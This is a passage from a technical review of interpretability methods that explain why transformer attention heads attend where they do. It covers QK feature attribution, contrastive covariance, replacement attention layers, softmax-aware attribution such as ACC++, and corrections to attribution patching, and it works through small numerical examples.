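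When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features in the queries, the prediction of "grand" weakened considerably, and the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. The result is consistent with the OV side turning "small" into "large" and the QK side determining when that happens, a role that is hidden when the attention pattern is frozen.

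#### Multiple choice

For the question about World War II, "correct answer" features on the key side contribute heavily to the scores of the heads that carry the edges from option B. These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend more to correct answers in general. The same features also interact with query features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the effect.

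Kamath and colleagues intervened on the keys of the answer tokens, which they define as everything from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content. In one version, they weakened the "correct answer" features for option B. In two others, they also added these features to either option A or option C. They take the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism.

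QK attribution traces the answer "B" back to "correct answer" features on the correct option, but it doesn't show how those features arise. They seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question. Error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens, so the researchers could not determine how the model recognizes the right year.

#### Checking a statement

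The last case is probably the strongest argument for explaining attention. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from broad features for nouns. These inputs differ a little between the prompts, but not in a way that would explain the opposite answers.

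Concordance heads, as Kamath and colleagues call them, carry the edge when the statement is true, and discordance heads carry it when the statement is false. In both sets, color features at the destination interact with banana features at the source. Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score, and pairing red with banana does the reverse. When the heads in a set attend, they output that set's answer, true or false.

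For the true statement, the researchers changed only the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer flipped to "No" at moderate strength. Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to be accepted as correct, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

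The concordance heads also respond to sums. In "18+5=23", features for numbers that are 5 apart interact with the feature for "5" and raise the heads' score. In "18+6=23", the interaction lowers the score. The researchers found no clear signs in either task that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ support this account without relying on any dictionary. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a query and a key both computed from $v$ have a score proportional to $\lambda \lVert v\rVert^2$. A match therefore raises the score if $\lambda$ is positive and lowers it if $\lambda$ is negative. The eigenvalues are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads.

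These interventions are good evidence that the named features influence attention. They don't show that the features account for most of the score, since a modest contribution can change which of two tokens with similar scores gets more attention. The cases also come from one model and a handful of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues label the heads only by what they do on those prompts.

### The same heads on other text

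Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads over a broad range of text, to re-examine one of the heads from the multiple-choice case. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also took part in classifying sentiment and continuing a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature was active when the model was about to produce such content, and the OV side copied it.

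The features were different in each setting. Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and found that the features closest to it after the projection also marked relevance, although their vectors were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. This suggests that the head has one general behavior involving many feature pairs. That is their best guess, but they can't yet describe the behavior precisely enough to test it on new examples. Either way, the original label, "answer selection", was too narrow.

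QK attributions on examples can also miss the limits of a rule. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which seems to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all of these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The tokens alone can mislead, as a third head shows. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The top pair in the QK attribution is a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median weight of 0.27.

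This fits a broader tendency of the head to attend to things that don't belong together. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign, the country token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. But many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit this tendency, so Luger and colleagues regard it as only part of what the head does.

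### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find query–key features without a dictionary. The researcher chooses a property and collects queries $q$ together with two kinds of keys $k$, those that match the query on this property and those that do not. Everything else should stay the same. The method subtracts one average product from the other:

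$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big] .$$

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the property is the value of the first coordinate. The product of the first coordinates is always 1 when the property matches and −1 when it doesn't. The second coordinates are independent, so their products average 0 in both cases, as do the products of a first and a second coordinate. The difference $\Delta C$ therefore has a 2 in the top left corner, the entry for the chosen property, and zeros elsewhere. In general, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions it occupies.

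Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial retrieval task with two known properties. Their method recovered the correct dimensions as long as the head was large enough to represent both properties. Swapping two tokens' key components in both subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other.

Some heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B attend to the members of a requested category, such as the fruits in a list. With five categories, each category needed only one dimension. Swapping the components in these five dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping those in five random dimensions. The swap did not move all the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

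Another task gives a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about which box holds a particular object. Here the method separated a signal of two or three dimensions that encodes the object's position in the list from one of nine or ten dimensions that encodes which object it is. Swapping either signal moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Lee and colleagues use the same subspaces to split an attention score into three parts. They project the query onto the subspace for the order signal, project what is left onto the subspace for the object signal, and keep the remainder. The dot products of these three pieces with the key add up to the score. The remainder is analogous to the error terms in QK attribution, and it can be large. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever signal the researcher projects out first.

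Contrastive covariance avoids working with millions of features and their pairs, but it finds only the properties that someone thought to test. Kamath and colleagues' method can find unexpected results, such as the discordance heads, but contrastive covariance seems better suited to checking a specific hypothesis about a head, especially when no good feature dictionary exists for the model.

### Replacing the head as the unit

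All of these analyses explain one head's scores at a time. If a behavior is spread over several heads, each of which also does other things, a single head's score may have no clean explanation. Researchers call this attention superposition. Three kinds of learned component aim to provide better units, and they differ in what they do about the attention pattern:

| Component | Source of the attention pattern | Can explain the pattern? |
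|---|---|---|
| Attention-output dictionary | The original heads | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A mixture of the original heads' patterns | No |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New queries and keys, learned in training | Yes, for the replacement |

An attention-output dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on an attention layer's outputs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides each feature's activation among the heads, and then among the source tokens by freezing the attention patterns. The features can combine the outputs of several heads, but they don't explain why those heads attended to the tokens they did.

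In a multi-token transcoder, each feature has an encoder that reads the source tokens, a decoder that writes at the destination, and its own fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns to connect them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence of attention superposition.

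The same researchers also tried to learn the patterns with an "attention replacement layer", which has very many simple heads and is trained to imitate an original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, including ones that seemed to perform induction, but the results stayed messy, which the team attributed mainly to difficulties with training. A second attempt, QK diagonalization, allows each query feature to interact with only one key feature, so the number of pairs does not grow quadratically with the number of features. With one dimension per feature, it did not reproduce the original patterns accurately using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, however many others the researchers added.

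In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a replacement attention layer to work at scale. Their method, Lorsa, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active on each token. Each new head reads one direction at the source token and writes one direction at the destination token. Groups of 64 heads share their queries and keys, so each layer has 96 different attention patterns. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

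One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you". Its score comes mainly from query features for the current word, such as "thank", and key features for a "you" that follows the same word. In the original model, two heads share this behavior almost equally. He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. In automated interpretability tests, Lorsa did better than a sparse autoencoder in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, now offers attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both Lorsa heads and transcoder features.

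Since Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, a QK attribution for one of its heads explains the replacement's attention scores rather than the original model's. He et al. report that these queries and keys are not just copies of the original model's. This can help Lorsa separate behaviors that share a head, but the replacement could also attend to the right token for a different reason than the original model does. Ruling this out would require interventions on the original model.

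It is unclear how common attention superposition is. Luger and colleagues suspect that it exists, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behavior is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear when several heads are examined together. This is a stricter standard than a behavior being spread over several heads, which He and colleagues measured, because two heads can share a behavior and each still be interpretable.

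Better units may still have complicated attention scores. Lorsa reduces the OV side of each head to one dimension, but its accuracy dropped substantially when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads had. QK diagonalization also worked poorly with only one dimension. Luger and colleagues hope that most attention behaviors need only about two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before. If some need nearly all of a head's dimensions (128 in Llama 3.1 8B), even a perfect list of feature pairs might be too long to serve as an explanation.

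## Explaining attention weights through the softmax competition

The softmax depends only on differences between attention scores, so a list of the feature pairs behind one score doesn't explain the corresponding attention weight. A component that adds the same amount to every source token's score has no effect on the weights, even if it accounts for most of the attended token's score. A component that lowers only the competing tokens' scores raises the attended token's weight without contributing to its score.

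### Ranking components by score and by weight

Suppose the scores in the running example, 2, 1 and 0, come from three earlier components that write to the destination token. If we ignore normalization, each score is the sum of the three components' contributions. The table compares each component's contribution to the first token's score with how much that token's weight falls when we remove the component and recompute the softmax.

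| Component | Contributions to the three scores | Contribution to the first score | Fall in the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Attracting | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| Suppressing | 0, −0.5, −1.5 | 0 | 0.213 |

The two measures rank the components in opposite orders. The uniform component matters most by score and not at all by weight, and the reverse is true of the suppressing component.

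### Comparing two source tokens

There is an exact answer to the question of why a head attends to one token more than to another. The log-ratio of two weights is the difference between their scores, so if $C_{ci}$ is the contribution of component $c$ to the score of source $i$, then

$$\log\frac{a_i}{a_k} = s_i - s_k = \sum_c \big(C_{ci} - C_{ck}\big) .$$

The components' contributions add up to the log-ratio of two weights exactly, without any gradient or approximation. In the example, the log-ratio of the first weight to the third is 2. The suppressing component contributes 1.5 of this, the attracting component 0.5 and the uniform component nothing. Removing the suppressing component would therefore reduce the ratio of the weights by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, from 7.39 to 1.65. Researchers can also subtract one token's expansion into feature pairs from another's, which cancels any term that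 is equal for both tokens.

The answer depends on which token is used for comparison. If it is the second token instead of the third, the attracting and suppressing components contribute 0.5 each. A large log-ratio also doesn't mean that a head attends much to either token. Weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 have a log-ratio of 4.6, but 99% of the attention goes to other tokens.

A comparison with all the other tokens at once is harder, because the log-odds of a token are

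$$\log\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} = s_i - \log\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_k} ,$$

and the last term is not a sum over components. An attribution method can either replace this term with something linear or deal with the softmax directly.

### Linear methods

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split raw attention scores in GPT-2 Small into terms. They used the singular value decomposition of each head's QK matrix, and this decomposition pairs 64 directions in the destination's vector with 64 in the source's. Each pair contributes one term to the score. They treated the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less as noise and kept the rest. For example, if the terms are 3, 2, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the last three add up to −0.1, so only 3 and 2 remain. On real prompts, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, often two or three.

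This makes scores much easier to explain, since a researcher only has to find which earlier heads wrote in a few directions. But the terms still add up to the raw score, so a term that is equal for every source token can count as signal even though it doesn't change the attention weights.

Their next method, attention-causal communication (ACC), which they presented in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), removes this problem. As Franco and Crovella explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear quantity called relative attention, which is a token's score minus the plain average of all the other scores:

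$$s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} s_k .$$

Relative attention equals the average of the token's log-ratios to each of the other tokens, so a contribution that adds the same amount to every token's score cancels. But the average counts every competitor equally, even one that could never receive much attention. Suppose a head has 20 source tokens. The attended token and one competitor both score 2, and the other 18 tokens score −5, so the attended token has a weight of 0.496. Lowering the 18 tokens' scores by 5 raises the attended token's relative attention by 4.74 but its weight by only 0.004. Lowering the high-scoring competitor's score by 5 instead raises the attended token's relative attention by only 0.26 but increases its weight to 0.977.

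A token with more than an equal share of the weight always has positive relative attention, but positive relative attention doesn't guarantee such a share. For example, with scores of 2, 5 and −10, the first token has a relative attention of 4.5 but a weight of only 0.05.

### Attribution through the softmax

Franco and colleagues call their successor to ACC "ACC++". It looks for a small set of contributions whose removal would push the true attention weight below a threshold. For one head and one pair of tokens, the steps are:

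1. Split the destination's vector into the outputs of all earlier components, and project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has about 7,500 of them.
2. Compute how much each candidate contributes to the score of every source token.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the chosen weight, using integrated gradients.
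4. Remove the candidates in this order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight is below the threshold.

A separate search covers the source side, with the query held fixed. In this search, removing a candidate means removing what a component writes in one direction at every source token, because content that is the same at every source token would not shift attention toward any of them.

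The threshold is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of available source tokens and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. Franco and colleagues chose this range because it separated the many nearly uniform weights in their data from the few unusually large ones. For their English prompts, they set $k$ to 2.5, so a destination with 20 available sources had a threshold of 0.125.

#### The integrated-gradients formula

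The ranking multiplies all of the head's scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. Let $a_k(t)$ be the softmax weights for the scores $t s_1, \dots, t s_n$. The attribution of candidate $c$ for the weight on source $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 a_j(t)\,\Big(C_{cj} - \sum_k a_k(t)\,C_{ck}\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to the attended token's score with its weighted average contribution over all source tokens. It is zero when the candidate contributes equally to every token's score and positive when the candidate lowers only the competitors' scores. Competitors with more attention weight count for more, which corrects the main fault of relative attention. The bracket comes from the softmax Jacobian. Averaging along the path avoids relying on the derivative at the recorded scores, which is close to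 zero when attention is saturated.

If the three components in the example are the candidates, their attributions are 0 for the uniform one, 0.120 for the attracting one and 0.212 for the suppressing one, which are very close to the effects of removing them. With a threshold of 0.5, the search would remove the suppressing component, leaving a weight of 0.452, and then stop. If it ranked components by their contribution to the first score instead, it would have to remove all three, including the uniform component, which has no effect on the weight.

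Franco and colleagues calculate the attributions once and don't update them after each removal. The resulting set is sure to bring the weight below the threshold, but a smaller set might also do so, especially if several candidates have overlapping effects.

#### The choice of baseline

At $t = 0$ all scores are zero and every source token has a weight of $1/n$. The attributions therefore add up to $a_j - 1/n$, the difference between the actual weight and an equal share. In the example this is $0.665 - 0.333 = 0.332$. The baseline matches the removal step, because removing every candidate also leaves all scores at zero. The weight is then $1/n$, which is below the threshold, so the search can always reach the threshold.

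Starting from any other constant score would change nothing, but an uneven baseline would change what is being explained. If the suppressing component reflected a fixed preference of the head, a researcher could include it in the baseline, whose scores would then be 0, −0.5 and −1.5. The first token would start with a weight of 0.547. The attracting component would be credited with all of the remaining 0.119, and the suppressing component, which had mattered most, would be credited with nothing.

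The baseline could also come from a second prompt with matching positions. The attributions would then explain why the weight differs between the prompts, and a candidate with the same contributions in both would get zero. This baseline may suit heads that normally attend to a sink. Such a head rarely or never attends uniformly, so with the zero baseline, part of the attribution may explain its usual attention to the sink instead of its response to the text.

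### Circuits for indirect object identification

To trace a circuit, Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly affect the logit of the correct answer, apply ACC++ to each head that attends strongly, and repeat for the heads that wrote the signals. They compared the resulting graphs with those from ACC on indirect object identification, the task from the RelP experiments:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
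|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Across this task and two others, the number of nodes fell by 38% to 93%. Part of the reduction may come from the more precise candidates, since ACC selected directions and components separately. These figures therefore don't isolate the benefit of using the true weight.

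#### How the circuits cluster

For their main experiment, Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many pairs of edge and singular direction they shared.

The circuits split cleanly by name order in GPT-2 Small and grouped by wording in Pythia-160M. For example, when the wording contained "to" twice, Pythia's circuit used a head an additional time to mark the second "to". In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated somewhat by name order, but neither name order nor wording divided them sharply. The groups were clearer when the comparison included singular directions than when it used only components, so models often seem to reuse the same heads with different signals.

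For example, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small (counting both from 0) moves the answer to the final "to" in both name orders, but the signals it receives there have negative cosine similarity between the two orders. When the answer comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which favors "Kelly" over "Jack". When the answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", this cue isn't available, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

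This account rests on one representative circuit from each group. Language models wrote the descriptions of the signals and helped select the main paths. In a larger automated test, a model judged whether each description was a better fit for text that strongly activated the signal than for random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues point out that the test only distinguishes a signal from noise, so a description that passes may still be imprecise.

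They repeated the clustering with 800 prompts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Pairs of languages that differed more in syntax also tended to differ more in their circuits, with a correlation of 0.83, but there were only six pairs.

#### Causal checks

Removing the selected signals lowers the attention weight by construction, so a drop in the weight is not independent evidence that the signals affect the model's answers. Franco and colleagues tested that effect separately by ablating and amplifying the signals while the model performed the task. These edits changed performance much more than the same edits to random signals. The edited residual stream vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, so the effect is unlikely to come from pushing the model into an abnormal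 state.

These checks support the claim that the signals affect behavior. However, they used the data set from the earlier ACC work instead of the 3,000 prompts, so they don't directly test the explanation of why circuits differ between name orders.

ACC++ also leaves out a large part of the computation. Its edges explain where heads attend, but not where the content they move came from. If an MLP layer wrote a signal, the method does not trace what caused the layer to write it. An attribution graph with frozen patterns has the opposite limitation, since it traces the content but takes the attention patterns as given.

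### Attribution through queries, keys and values

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace both where heads attend and what they move. Their method, UNPACK, starts with the answer's logit and passes credit backward through the model, using a single forward pass and no gradients. At each head, it divides the credit among the source tokens, and then among the earlier components that contributed through the keys, queries and values. By default, each of the three gets a third of the credit.

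They tested several versions on 100 prompts with GPT-2 Small. The best version with all three branches gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of prompts, compared with 21% for the best version with only the key branch. UNPACK also recovered three connections between groups of heads that earlier patching experiments had found. In at least 95% of traces, the expected heads were among the main contributors through the expected branch, with a median rank of 3 or better. They also tested five larger models, all from the Pythia family. The correct name got the most credit on every prompt in the four models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on 76% of prompts in the smallest model, which has 160 million.

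The method accounts for the softmax when measuring a component's influence on a head, but not when passing credit through the queries or keys. Chen and colleagues measure influence by the standard deviation of a component's contributions across source tokens. This is zero for a uniform component, and in the running example it is 0.236 for the attracting component and 0.624 for the suppressing one. But UNPACK divides the credit among components according to their shares of the attended token's raw score. The uniform component would then receive 75% of the query branch's credit, the attracting component 25% and the suppressing component none.

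The equal split between the three branches is also a convention. If a head attends evenly to all tokens regardless of the input, its queries and keys still receive two thirds of the credit. The good results on name prompts show that UNPACK can find the right heads and tokens, but the exact division of credit between routing and content has little meaning.

Chen and colleagues also removed components from the inputs to later attention layers and measured the increase in prediction error. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this increase and the components' strength was between 0.72 and 0.86. This is fairly good evidence that strong components matter, though it doesn't test how the method passes credit backward. The appendix describes the measure in this experiment as an absolute mean, not a standard deviation, so a uniform contribution would raise it.

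### Finding inhibitory effects

ACC++ can find a component that suppresses competing tokens, because suppressing them raises the chosen weight. It doesn't search for components that keep attention away from the chosen token, because those have negative attributions and the search removes the most positive candidates first. It also starts from weights above the threshold, so it skips tokens that a head has suppressed to a weight near zero.

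A researcher could apply the integrated-gradients formula to a suppressed token and start with the most negative attributions, but the numbers would be small. With 20 source tokens, a weight of 0.0005 is only 0.0495 below an equal share, so the attributions sum to −0.0495. The log-ratio is more informative. If the attended token has a weight of 0.9, the log-ratio of the suppressed token's weight to the attended token's is about −7.5, and the researcher can divide this exactly among the components.

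An analyst still has to decide which token the head might have attended to instead. For one destination token with 20 source tokens, the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small give 2,736 comparisons between the most attended token and another one. Most of those other tokens probably never came close to receiving the most attention.

In indirect object identification, the repeated name is the obvious wrong answer to compare against. Chen and colleagues still needed matched prompts with three different names to measure its suppression. There, the third name received 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. When a repeated name filled the same position, that second mention received 7.3%, while the first mention received 22.2%. Ordinary text rarely comes with such a control, so a researcher has to construct one by guessing what the model is suppressing.

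## Why gradients miss effects that pass through saturated attention

In a saturated head, the derivative at the recorded scores is close to zero. Attribution patching relies on that single derivative, so it can greatly underestimate an effect that passes through a saturated softmax. Franco and colleagues therefore average gradients along a path.

Researchers accept the risk of missing these effects because patching every component exactly can be impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and patching each one would need its own run. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect as $(n' - n)\cdot\partial L/\partial n$, with the derivative taken on the original prompt. This first-order Taylor expansion assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial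 rate from $n$ to $n'$.

### One saturated weight

Suppose a head gives a source token a weight of $a = 0.99$, and a patch to that token's key lowers its score by 5 relative to the other scores. The derivative of the softmax weight with respect to the score is $a(1-a) = 0.0099$, so the gradient estimate of the drop in weight is about 0.05. The token's odds actually fall from 99 to $99e^{-5} \approx 0.667$, which lowers its weight to 0.40, a drop of 0.59, or about 12 times the estimate.

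As in the running example, the gradient estimate is too small because the slope steepens as attention moves away from saturation. The table repeats this calculation for other starting attention weights.

| Starting weight | Change in relative score | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −5 | −0.05 | −0.59 |
| 0.01 | +5 | +0.05 | +0.59 |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1.25 | −0.49 |
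| 0.40 | +5 | +1.20 | +0.59 |
| 0.99 | +5 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

The first and fourth rows describe changes between the same two states of the head, in opposite directions. The gradient misses most of the effect when computed at the saturated state, but at the other state it overstates the effect by a factor of two and predicts a weight above 1. The error in attribution patching therefore depends on which of the two prompts the gradient is computed on.

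Overestimates do less harm than underestimates in the workflow that Kramár and colleagues recommend. Researchers rank all components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects, which exposes any overestimates among them. A component whose effect is badly underestimated may rank too low for anyone to check.

### The QK fix

Kramár and colleagues propose a variant of attribution patching called AtP\*, whose main change is the QK fix. When the patched activation is a query or a key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. With $a_k$ for the original weights in one destination's row, $a_k'$ for the recomputed ones, and $g_k = \partial L/\partial a_k$, the row's contribution to the estimate is

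$$\sum_k (a_k' - a_k)\, g_k .$$

Recomputing the attention pattern is straightforward for queries. Each query belongs to one destination, so patching it can change every score in that destination's row but no other row. The researchers save the queries from the second prompt, combine them with the keys from the original prompt, and apply the softmax. This takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention.

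Keys take more work because a source's key affects one score in the row of every destination that can attend to it. With $T$ tokens, recomputing all the rows separately for each key would take on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. But when a single score changes, the other weights in the row keep their proportions, so the whole row follows from the new weight of the patched token $t$. The row's contribution simplifies to

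$$\frac{a_t' - a_t}{1 - a_t}\,\Big(g_t - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big) ,$$

and the new weight $a_t'$ comes directly from the change in the token's odds. The total is then on the order of $T^2$ operations, about a thousand times fewer for a text of 1,024 tokens. For all queries and keys together, the fix costs less than two forward passes.

Plain attribution patching multiplies the same bracket by $a_t D$, where $D$ is the change in the score. The fix therefore rescales each row's estimate by the ratio of the true change in weight to the predicted change. For the token with a weight of 0.99, this makes the row's contribution about 12 times as large. In the running example, raising the third score by 2 lowers the head's output by 0.575. The formula above also gives 0.575, while the first-order estimate was 0.284.

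This agreement holds in general. Patching a query or key doesn't change the values, and with the values fixed, a head's output is linear in its attention weights, so the QK fix computes the change in that head's output exactly. Any remaining error comes from later layers, which the method still treats as linear.

#### Evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the second. They patched each head's query, key, value and output at every position in Pythia-12B and compared the true ranking of these components with the estimated one. Plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially keys and queries. For many of these, the patch changed the attention weights a lot, as one would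 expect if saturation caused the errors. The QK fix removed most of these errors.

This is good evidence that saturation matters in practice, though the plot covers only one pair of prompts. The fix also helped on average across 120 pairs of name prompts, and the researchers recommend it for queries and keys in that setting. They evaluated only the ranking of components, not how close the corrected estimates are to the true effect sizes. AtP\* did notably worse on the name task when they patched in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the second one, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

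#### Cancellation between paths

AtP\* includes another correction because attribution patching can also miss an effect when no head is saturated. A model component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can be large relative to the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a fifth of the true effect.

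The remedy, GradDrop, computes the estimate once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the example is from a 12-layer model and the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02, so the result is $1.20/11 \approx 0.11$. This is close to the true 0.10 only by luck, but the component no longer drops out of the top of the ranking.

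GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation. It is also less useful for averages over many prompts, because whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. Neither correction guarantees that no effects are missed, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

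### Tokens that stand in for one another

The QK fix recovers the true effect of changing one key, but that effect can itself be misleading. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), Edin, Christensen and colleagues describe a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value. If one token's score falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. They call this attention self-repair. It happens within a single softmax, whereas *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) documents compensation through normalization and later neurons.

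If three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is about 0.997.

| Change | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | |
| First score lowered by 10 | 0.993 | 0.003 |
| Second score lowered by 10 | 0.993 | 0.003 |
| Both scores lowered by 10 | 0.013 | 0.983 |

Neither token matters much on its own, but together they account for nearly the whole output. Saturation has nothing to do with this, since both weights are near one half, where a weight responds most strongly to its own score. The derivative of the output is small because weight mostly moves between tokens with the same value. Edin and colleagues rewrite the earlier formula for this derivative as a sum over pairs of tokens:

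$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_k a_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

A term is small if token $k$ has little weight or if shifting weight between tokens $j$ and $k$ would not affect the output. When all the tokens with substantial weight are interchangeable, every term is small. Specifically, if $g_k$ is the same for all tokens with weights above some $\epsilon$, the derivative for each of those tokens is at most proportional to $\epsilon$.

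The QK fix can't show that either key matters, because patching one key has a true effect of only 0.003. But a query patch can lower both scores at once. The ordinary gradient would predict a fall of 0.033 for such a patch, whereas recomputing the row gives the full 0.983. So with the QK fix, a researcher could find that the query matters a great deal while no single key seems to.

#### Gradient interaction modifications

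Edin and colleagues want a component's score to reflect what happens when several components change together. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature before taking its derivative, holds normalization denominators constant, and applies the half-rule from relevance propagation.

The higher temperature flattens the attention pattern, which gives more weight to tokens with different values. At a temperature of 2, the three weights in the example become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula gives a derivative of 0.019 for each of the first two scores, about 11 times the original 0.0017. Flattening also increases the slope in a saturated head. With one competitor, a weight of 0.99 becomes 0.909, and $a(1-a)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.083. But the temperature is a heuristic. The researchers chose it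 because it approximated joint ablation well in their experiments, and the modified derivative is not the exact effect of any particular patch.

GIM reportedly achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and beat other gradient methods at attributing predictions to input tokens across seven models and six datasets. Arora and colleagues have since reported a much higher benchmark score for their learned ranking. The benchmark result also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax change, since GIM's other two modifications have a large effect when combined. Still, the benchmark suits GIM's purpose because it replaces many components at once, so a method that gives low scores to two interchangeable tokens could lose both.

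### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach, which treats the error of attribution patching as a missing term in a Taylor series. If a patch changes an activation $n$ by $\delta$, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$E = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta) ,$$

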